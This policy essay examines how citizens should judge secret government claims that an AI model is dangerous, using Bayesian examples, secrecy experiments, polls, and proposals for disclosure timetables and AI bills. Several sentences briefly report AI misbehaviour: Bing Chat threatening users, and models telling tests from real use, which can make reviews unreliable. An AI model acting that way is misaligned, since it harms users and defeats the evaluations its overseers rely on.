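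Most of the announcements in this example are about unreal threats, because unreal threats are nine times as common as real ones. Many people would still guess a higher figure, since officials nearly always speak up about real threats. If two other people heard the same claim and reasoned correctly, one who started out 50% sure the threat was real would end at 75%, and one who started at 1% would end at about 3%.

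### A second opinion

Now suppose somebody else examines the evidence, and confirms real threats 90% of the time and unreal ones 10% of the time. A confirmation is then nine times more likely if the threat is real, so it raises the odds from 1:3 to 9:3, a probability of 75%. If the checker declines to confirm, the citizen's estimate falls to about 4%, lower than before officials spoke.

This works only if the checker could have reached a different answer. If the checker just repeats the officials' summary, confirming 95% of their real threats and 90% of their false alarms, the estimate rises only from 25% to about 26%. For the same reason, a hundred newspapers quoting one official add almost no evidence. Britain's confirmation of the cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 falls somewhere between an independent check and simple repetition, depending on how much its experts worked out for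 themselves.

The dispute over Fable shows how easily people can count one source as several. Six companies separately finding a bypass would be strong evidence, but the public heard about five of them from a single unnamed official, who may have exaggerated the companies' findings.

### A reputation for exaggeration

If officials often raise false alarms, their claims are worth less. The citizen still starts at 10% in each row of this table, and officials still announce 90% of real threats:

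| How often officials announce an unreal threat | Her estimate after their claim | After an independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 25% | 75% |
| 60% | 14% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |

In the last row, officials announce real and unreal threats equally often, so she learns nothing from their claim. An independent checker is still useful, so officials with a poor reputation have the most to gain from allowing one.

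It is hard to know which row applies. The Iraq documents of 2002 are a reason to choose a lower row, and the Ukraine warnings of 2022 are a reason to choose a higher one, but neither case was about AI. When officials restrict a technology on secret evidence, people often never learn whether the threat was real, so officials may not build up a track record at all.

A specific claim deserves more belief than a vague warning of a "grave threat", because officials are less likely to say something false when rival developers could disprove it.

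### Do people trust secret information more?

The psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd tested this in three experiments for *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014). An account of the study, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), describes the first two. In one, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and read one good and one bad fact about each of four foreign politicians. Some thought the bad fact was classified and the good one public, and others thought the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, support for the politicians averaged 2.53 when the bad fact was secret and 3.01 when the good one was.

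In the second experiment, 56 students read two real government papers that argued opposite sides of a question about a fighter jet sale. The researchers randomly described one paper as formerly classified and the other as always public. On average, students rated the quality of "secret" papers 7.46 out of 11 and "public" ones 6.93 (Richey, 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*).

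The third experiment used a 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. The researchers explained in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* in The New York Times that people who thought the memo had been secret found it more accurate and useful. They also thought the National Security Council's decisions based on it were wiser.

The effect in the second experiment was only about half a point on an 11-point scale, and the samples were small. The participants could also read the documents, whereas citizens in the grid example have only an official's word that documents exist. Not seeing the documents might make citizens more impressed, because they can imagine stronger evidence than the file contains, or less impressed, because they have no evidence to judge. The experiments also predate the Snowden leaks, which may have changed attitudes.

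The participants may not have been making a mistake. Dick Heuer, a reader of Richey's post, objected that preferring secret information is a bias only if secret information is no better. The researchers accept that it sometimes is better, for instance when it shows what a rival plans to do. Another reader replied that trusting secret information more is a useful rule of thumb that stops working if officials classify too much. Indeed, if agencies classify weak material as readily as strong material, the secret label should not change how much a reader believes the material.

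### Do people mind secrecy if the policy works?

The political scientist Rachel Myrick asked whether Americans object to secrecy itself or only to bad results. For *Why So Secretive?* (2020), she ran three experiments in November 2018 with about 1,000 American adults in each. Participants read about two invented crises. In one, a dictator tortured people while rebels tried to overthrow him, and the United States helped the rebels. The government either informed the public or kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7, learned whether the operation had succeeded, and rated their approval again.

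Before people knew the result, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points in two of the experiments. In the third it lowered approval by 0.9, because participants read that military experts thought secrecy would not affect the outcome. Once people knew the result, secrecy lowered approval by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, while success raised it by about 1.2. Myrick concludes that the public has only a weak preference for openness. Participants in a fourth sample gave only one rating, after reading the whole story including the result, and minded secrecy even less.

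These experiments measured approval of hidden operations, not belief in a hidden threat. Participants were also told for certain whether the operation had worked, whereas people would rarely know whether suspending an AI model had worked. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to argue that comments from unnamed officials can increase support for military force by leading people to expect the policy to succeed. If the same is true of AI restrictions, an anonymous briefing could win support for one without giving people anything they can check.

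People seem to care why officials keep a secret. In a later experiment on diplomacy, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick varied the government's reason for secrecy. Participants tolerated secrecy more when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. But a government trying to avoid criticism is likely to say that it is protecting sensitive information.

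### Do reasons make people accept a decision?

In some experiments, giving reasons for a decision made it seem fairer, and specific reasons helped more. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters rejecting requests, such as an application for a daycare place. Compared with letters that gave no reason, letters that said only that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations" raised fairness ratings by about 0.35 points on a 7-point scale. Letters that explained the particular case, for instance that the chosen daycare centres were full, raised them by about one point.

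An official who says only "national security" is giving much the same kind of empty reason, and will probably get some credit for it. In one of the three scenarios, about university admission, the empty reason worked about as well as a specific one when a human had signed the letter. Participants could not check whether the daycare centres were really full, so an invented reason would presumably have worked equally well. The results therefore do not show that reasons help people spot a bad decision.

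The results were quite different for a moral controversy. Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä (2019), in *A Matter of Life or Death*, asked 1,243 people in Finland about an imagined recommendation on legalising euthanasia. Adding an argument had no overall effect on how legitimate people found the process. Approval of the process rose by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people who liked the recommendation, and fell by about 0.02 among those who disliked it. People rated the process somewhat more legitimate when experts made the recommendation than when politicians did.

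Suspending an AI model is partly like a daycare refusal, which applies a rule to a case, and partly like the question of euthanasia, on which most people already have a view and have heard both arguments. Users might accept a specific fact about what the model did, but a general speech about safety could annoy those who have already decided that officials are overreacting.

Officials may not need to open the whole process to the public. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues studied decisions about schools in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2011). They found that giving careful reasons after a closed meeting could make people noticeably more willing to accept the way the decision was made. Opening the meeting increased acceptance further only when the participants argued respectfully and rationally.

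In an experiment with 1,099 people, *Transparency actually* (de Fine Licht) found that what outside sources said about a process's openness affected people's impressions more than its actual openness did. A government could therefore gain acceptance by getting others to praise its openness while disclosing very little.

### Too much deference and too much suspicion

People defer too much when they trust a claim more than the claimant's record warrants, or count a repetition of it as a second source. They may also be impressed by the secrecy itself. Swedish Defence University (2026) describes research on how people hint at secrets to gain status and credibility. David Bergman, discussing the findings, notes that knowing a secret loses its value once someone fully reveals it. An official may therefore prefer to hint even when it would be safe to publish more.

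Under Bayes' rule, hearing officials claim a threat should make someone more confident that it is fake only if officials are more likely to announce a threat when it is unreal than when it is real. This can happen, for example, if they keep quiet about real threats to protect a source and talk up imaginary ones to win votes. But someone who merely thinks officials exaggerate should usually become slightly more confident that the threat is real, or stay as confident as before.

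Whether people believe a threat claim too readily or too little probably depends a lot on politics. Myrick cites experiments by Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner (2017), in which party loyalty and opinions of the policy nearly overwhelmed people's constitutional worries about presidents acting alone. She expects people to criticise secrecy in the other party's government and forgive it in their own. The Finnish results suggest that people who lose from a decision are also harder to persuade. Loyal supporters may therefore be too trusting if they never used the suspended model, and opponents may be too sceptical if their businesses relied on it.

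Two people can also disagree sharply without either making a mistake. Suppose both start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the threat is real. If one thinks officials raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no threat, that person should end at 50%. If the other thinks they do so 80% of the time, that person should end at about 11%. Arguing about the model won't settle this, because they disagree about how reliable the officials are.

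In 2026, many Americans seemed to fear AI and distrust the people in charge of it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party was better on the issue. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a Quinnipiac computer scientist, said people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others.

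These polls measure general worry, not belief in a particular claim. Someone who is already worried may support a restriction even if the official's claim barely changes her view, and officials might mistake her support for trust in them. For example, if she starts out 50% sure the threat is real and thinks officials raise false alarms 60% of the time, the claim makes her only 60% sure.

### Do AI companies exaggerate the danger?

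AI companies also make claims that outsiders can't check, and they have money at stake. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it, David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, suggested that the company had a "boy who cried wolf" problem, according to Hyperdimensional. A company could profit from overstating danger because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, which may attract customers and investors. It could also profit if its warnings lead to expensive safety rules, which a large company can afford more easily than a small competitor.

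Many people believe warnings about AI that they cannot check. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity. But trust in a company has several parts. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured it by asking people whether they trusted AI companies, whether the makers of language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators could control every version of it. Someone who thinks developers can't control their systems might score low on this measure and still believe the developers' warnings.

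One reply to the charge is that warnings can hurt the company that issues them. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview, and a company that calls its own product dangerous risks a government ban. This makes an empty warning less likely, though the company may expect to earn the money back through publicity. Calls from AI leaders for a general slowdown are weaker evidence, because a slowdown that binds everyone might suit whoever is ahead.

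Another reply is that other people found similar dangers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, had little reason to help its marketing, but he argued that the cyber risks were not peculiar to Mythos and would soon appear across the industry. Sacks himself later said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos, and in June he defended the order against Anthropic's newer models by describing the bypass as access to a cyber weapon. He may have changed his mind because the newer models were stronger, but it is hard to justify dismissing a company's warnings as false alarms and then restricting its products for much the same danger.

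Neither reply shows that any particular warning is accurate. A company can be right that its models find software flaws and still exaggerate how much this helps criminals. Its interests can also change quickly. In April, Anthropic had some reason to make Mythos Preview sound formidable. In June, after the government restricted Fable, Anthropic had a strong reason to make the bypass sound minor, and it said the bypass was minor.

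A claim is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests, because the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. If Anthropic had admitted in June that the bypass was serious, or if officials had admitted that rival models could do the same things, the public could have learned a lot from the admission alone. Amazon's report comes fairly close to this kind of claim. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and stood to lose if the model was withdrawn, so it is less likely to have invented the problem. But Amazon also develops AI models, so the public would still need to know more about what the researchers found.

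## How much must be explained before an urgent measure, and how much after?

A citizen who thinks a secret threat has a 25% chance of being real may want officials to act now and explain later. But once officials have the restriction they wanted, they have little reason to explain it quickly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider version of this problem, the *evidence dilemma*. AI models improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and major laws take years. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious threat. Secrecy makes the dilemma worse, because outsiders who can't see the evidence can't help officials find out that they acted too early.

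### Act first and explain later

If the intercept in the grid example describes an attack planned for next week, a month of public consultation would end too late to help and, as with the bypass of Fable, could lead the attackers to act sooner.

Governments have often acted too late. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, and passed its main financial reform after the 2008 crisis had pushed unemployment to 10%. They think it might be impossible to respond late to a misaligned AI that is more intelligent than people. Their argument for acting early is weaker when the threat is a blackout, because a country can recover from one.

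*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding more evidence can be dangerous. Engineers discounted safety warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, partly because nine earlier launches had succeeded. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their products, so a regulator that waits for them to volunteer evidence of harm may be delayed for a long time. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023.

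However, the paper only partly supports a secret suspension. It distinguishes *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it, for instance by making them register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues think weak evidence is a reason to pass process regulation, because it produces more evidence. But they accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, which clearly includes switching off a model.

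Advocates of evidence-based policy can base their best reply on this concession. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, wrote in 2024 that the risks behind "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose, which is a reason to read it carefully but does not refute its argument. A tobacco company that demanded more proof was stalling, because it already had much of it. When the government holds the evidence, the people asking for it are those under restriction, and they have no other way to tell a real threat from an imaginary one. If officials don't have to meet any standard of evidence, they can restrict almost any product by describing a bad enough outcome.

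The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that estimating the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful, because nobody has past data to calibrate the estimate. This objection applies better to guesses about what a future model might do than to the grid example, where testers can count how often a particular model completes an attack.

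### Explain first

People who want the explanation first worry that temporary powers tend to last. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it. President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015. Almost ten years later, a presidential message printed as *House Document 119-13* still described a "continuing national emergency" and updated the criteria for sanctions. The threat from hackers remained, so each renewal may have been right. But the expiry date didn't force anyone to prove it, because the President both uses the emergency powers and decides whether to renew the emergency.

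Mistakes are also easier to correct before a measure starts. If officials consult the company before the suspension, its engineers can point out that the tester had switched the safeguards off. Once officials have defended the suspension in public, they would have to admit an embarrassing error to correct it.

Sudden restrictions may even reduce the number of warnings officials receive. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, predict "governance by streetlight", in which officials crack down on what they happen to notice and miss what developers hide. An executive who finds that an unreleased model has dangerous biological abilities might hesitate to tell a government that reacts unpredictably.

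An essay in Tech Policy Press adds that the government already explains itself in other dangerous fields. Drug approvals, vehicle safety rules and environmental permits all involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually review. The comparison works best for models that are not yet on sale. A new drug stays off the market while officials study it, so a slow process delays treatment but does not expose patients to an unsafe drug. But if millions of people are already using a model, they remain exposed to the danger during a slow process.

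### Ask for more as the measure grows

A compromise is to require more explanation when a measure is broader, longer or harder to reverse. A broad measure binds more people who are owed reasons, and is more likely to block harmless uses. If a measure lasts a long time, officials can no longer say they had no time to write a summary. If it is hard to reverse, a later explanation may come too late to save a company from closing.

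Officials can also have reason to act first and explain later when waiting would allow something that can't be undone. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that nobody can recall an open model after its release, or chips after they have left the country. A two-week hold on releasing an open model, by contrast, only delays the developer, so officials could justify it with fairly little explanation, even though a permanent ban would need a great deal.

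One objection is that the broadest measures may rest on the most dangerous evidence. The evidence for banning a whole line of biological research might be a method for making a pathogen, which officials should never publish. But they could publish the standard they applied and what they found, and show the method to more independent experts than they would for a narrower measure.

Officials could also avoid the rule by splitting a broad measure into orders that each look narrow, such as identical letters to ten companies. To prevent this, the rule would have to count related orders together.

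### When is a restriction worth its cost?

Suppose the threat to the grid has a 25% chance of being real. If it is real and officials ignore it, it will cause $1 billion in losses over the next 90 days. A restriction would prevent all of these losses but cost users and the company $100 million over the same period.

If a threat has a 25% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected harm from ignoring it is 25 units. A restriction that prevents this harm but causes 10 units of its own is therefore worthwhile. If a review then lowers the estimated chance to 5%, the expected harm from the threat falls to 5 units and officials should lift the restriction. The two options are equally harmful when the chance is 10%.

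If the review takes 30 days and the harm is equally likely on any day, waiting for the review before restricting the model leads to an expected loss of about 8.3 units. Restricting the model during the review leads to an expected loss of about 3.3 units, so on these figures it is better to act first.

The next 90 days are different, because officials can now use what the review found. They can't know in advance that it will be reassuring. If 25% is an honest estimate, any chance that the review lowers it must be balanced by a chance that the review raises it. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that the estimate falls to 5% and a one-third chance that it rises to 65%, which averages out at 25%. If the threat and the costs stay the same, officials have these options:

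| Policy for the next 90 days | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Lift the restriction without a review | 25 units |
| Continue it without a review | 10 units |
| Review the evidence, then lift at 5% or continue at 65% | About 6.7 units |

The review saves about 3.3 units every 90 days, or 13 over a year, which is more than was lost to the restriction in its first 90 days. The review is worth doing unless it loses more than it saves.

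An expiry date helps only if officials gather new evidence before it arrives. If the restriction lapses while the chance is still 25%, the public gets the worst result in the table. But officials have little reason to look for evidence that would end a restriction, because they would be blamed for an attack, while the company and its users bear the 10 units. A *time-limited measure*, which lapses on a set date unless officials justify it again, gives them a reason to review the evidence. If they miss the deadline for a good reason, a judge could grant one short extension so that a late report doesn't leave the public unprotected.

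### What the calculation leaves out

The 25% is the officials' figure, and nobody else can check it when the evidence is secret. If the true figure is 8%, the restriction isn't worthwhile, but officials who want to punish a company need only claim a higher one. A citizen who started at 10% and learns nothing from the officials' claim stays at 10%, where the costs are equal, and so has no reason to support the restriction.

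Abuse also does harm beyond a single case, because companies that fear a baseless suspension may stop criticising the government or reporting dangers to it. If each unexplained use of the power does 20 units of harm in this way, restricting the model does 30 units of harm rather than 10, and is no longer worthwhile at 25%. Nobody knows the real number, but it doesn't have to be very large to change whether the restriction is worthwhile.

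The calculation also holds only if the restriction works completely. If half the attackers would switch to a rival's model, the restriction prevents only 12.5 units of expected harm, barely more than it causes. Adding up the units also leaves out how the harm is distributed, since the suspension protects the power company's customers but harms the model's users.

### What current proposals would require

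When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days earlier, according to Just Security, its chief executive had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

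The company later turned its ideas into a draft bill and took it to Congress without publishing it. Politico obtained a copy in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department could order a suspension.

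The draft would give the public a standard to argue about and take the final decision away from the officials who want the restriction. But the standard defines the size of the harm much more clearly than its probability. In the grid example, it isn't clear whether a 25% chance makes a harm of about $1 billion "foreseeable" and "imminent". The company also has an obvious interest in a high threshold, which would make it harder for officials to repeat what they did in June. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and TechCrunch questioned how the system would keep the money from influencing the evaluators.

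Members of the House introduced a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. The bill would also let the government stop the release of risky models, according to Politico. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI systems. In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Maria Cantwell and some safety groups want the government to have a larger role in reviewing models than that bill would give it.

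Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought in July that Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI bill in 2026, so they wanted the executive to prepare in the meantime. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests two changes to the executive's testing scheme. At present the NSA both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that the standards agency NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

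These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. They are less independent of the government, because the Pentagon would choose the assessors and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The assessors might well catch a faulty test, but a citizen who suspects officials of a vendetta would still want a judge or a committee with security clearance to review the case.

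### A timetable for explaining

None of these proposals sets a full schedule for telling the public why officials restricted a model, but most of the parts are there. For a 90-day restriction, the parts might fit together like this:

| When | What officials publish | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Day one | The order, its legal basis and end date, the standard, and a short finding. The company also receives the gist of the secret evidence. | Anthropic's call for a clear statutory process, and the published threshold in its draft bill |
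| By day 30 | A declassified summary, an outside assessor's verdict, and the company's reply | The Federation of American Scientists' assessors, and the evaluators in both bills |
| At renewal, on day 90 | What officials have learned since day one, what the restriction has cost, and why a repair or a narrower order would not be enough | The continuing assessments in the FRONTIER Act, and the judge in Anthropic's draft |
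| On expiry | The file, with each deletion marked, and a statement of whether the threat proved real | Casper and colleagues' proposal that the public see redacted documents and authorities see full ones |

Casper and colleagues proposed their rule for AI companies, but it would work just as well for officials. They warn that companies avoid documenting dangers unless required to, and an agency has a similar reason not to record doubts about its own decision.

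Officials should have everything on the day-one list before they sign the order. If they can't name the law or say what level of danger justifies the measure, they aren't ready to impose it. American judges already work this way when they issue a temporary restraining order in an emergency without hearing the other side. They must state why the harm would be irreparable and why the other side received no notice, and the order normally lapses within 14 days.

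Thirty days is a reasonable deadline for the summary, because officials evidently think they can learn something useful about an unreleased model in the 30 days Executive Order 14409 allows. A judge should decide whether to renew the measure, because the long cyber emergency shows that an expiry date achieves little when the President can extend it alone.

The release on expiry matters even if the restriction ended long ago, because people can learn from it whether officials raised a false alarm and use that to decide how much to believe the next warning. Officials might still have to withhold a source's identity, but they could say whether the predicted attack was ever close to happening.

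### Testing it on a narrow order and a broad one

Suppose officials order the company to block one customer's account for 14 days while the police investigate. Announcing this on day one could alert the customer's accomplices. Officials could delay the announcement until the order ends, provided they tell a court and a cleared committee at once. The order would end before the 30-day and 90-day deadlines, so officials would only have to publish a short notice afterwards, which is reasonable for such a small measure. To stop them from avoiding the deadlines by reissuing the order, the law could require a summary once the orders total more than 30 days.

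Now suppose officials impose a two-year ban on releasing any open model above a certain level of biological capability. The timetable is too lenient for such a ban, which would affect developers who have done nothing wrong and might put some of them out of business. Officials could hold back releases for the first 90 days under the timetable, but they should use that time to publish the proposed standard and hear objections before imposing anything longer.

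Renewal is also harder to handle in this case. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that defenders can patch software in weeks, whereas vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer. Officials might truthfully report every 90 days that the danger is unchanged. With the figures from the grid example, each renewal would look worthwhile, but two years of them would cost 80 units. A defence that removed the danger for 30 units would cost more than one 90-day restriction but less than a year of them. Officials should therefore have to report progress on the defence at each renewal, or the ban may become a substitute for it.

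The public would also learn less about the biological ban than about the grid order. Even a general description of the models' abilities might be an idea hazard, so the summary would have to be vaguer and readers would depend more on the assessors. The June directive would have done worse than either order, because it had no end date and would have failed on day one.

### What if AI progress is very fast?

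Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic has asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve later ones. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. If a six-week delay makes a real difference to safety, a 90-day restriction is a large measure rather than a brief pause.

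Fast progress makes waiting more dangerous, but it also makes restrictions more damaging, because a suspended company falls further behind and its users lose a more useful tool. If the harm from the threat and the losses from the restriction both double, officials should still restrict a model only when the threat is more than 10% likely. But wrongly restricting a model, or wrongly leaving it available, now does twice as much damage per day, so the first review should come sooner, perhaps after two weeks.

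Evidence also goes out of date faster. Officials may find in March that no rival model can attack the grid, but if one can by June, suspending a single model would achieve little. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which may make reviews less reliable too. If a review lowers the estimated risk to 5%, officials should check whether the model could have recognised the test before they lift the restriction.

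If worrying new models appear every few weeks, officials could claim an emergency almost continuously, so they would need to do much of the explaining in advance. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that evaluation standards "cannot be spun up at the eleventh hour", and Mark and Scher doubt that ordinary rulemaking can keep pace with AI. Congress could debate the standard, the deadlines and the grounds for secrecy once, before anyone knows which model will be the first to meet the standard. Officials could then act within hours, and would have to explain only why a particular model met a standard that was already public.

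People who expect slower progress have less reason to accept such a shortcut, because they would expect a few months of public comment to do little harm. They could also fairly object that a forecast of very fast progress is a claim about a threat, and that officials who use it to justify emergency powers should publish their evidence for it. Most of that evidence would be test results showing how quickly models are improving, which officials can usually publish without exposing a source or helping an attacker.
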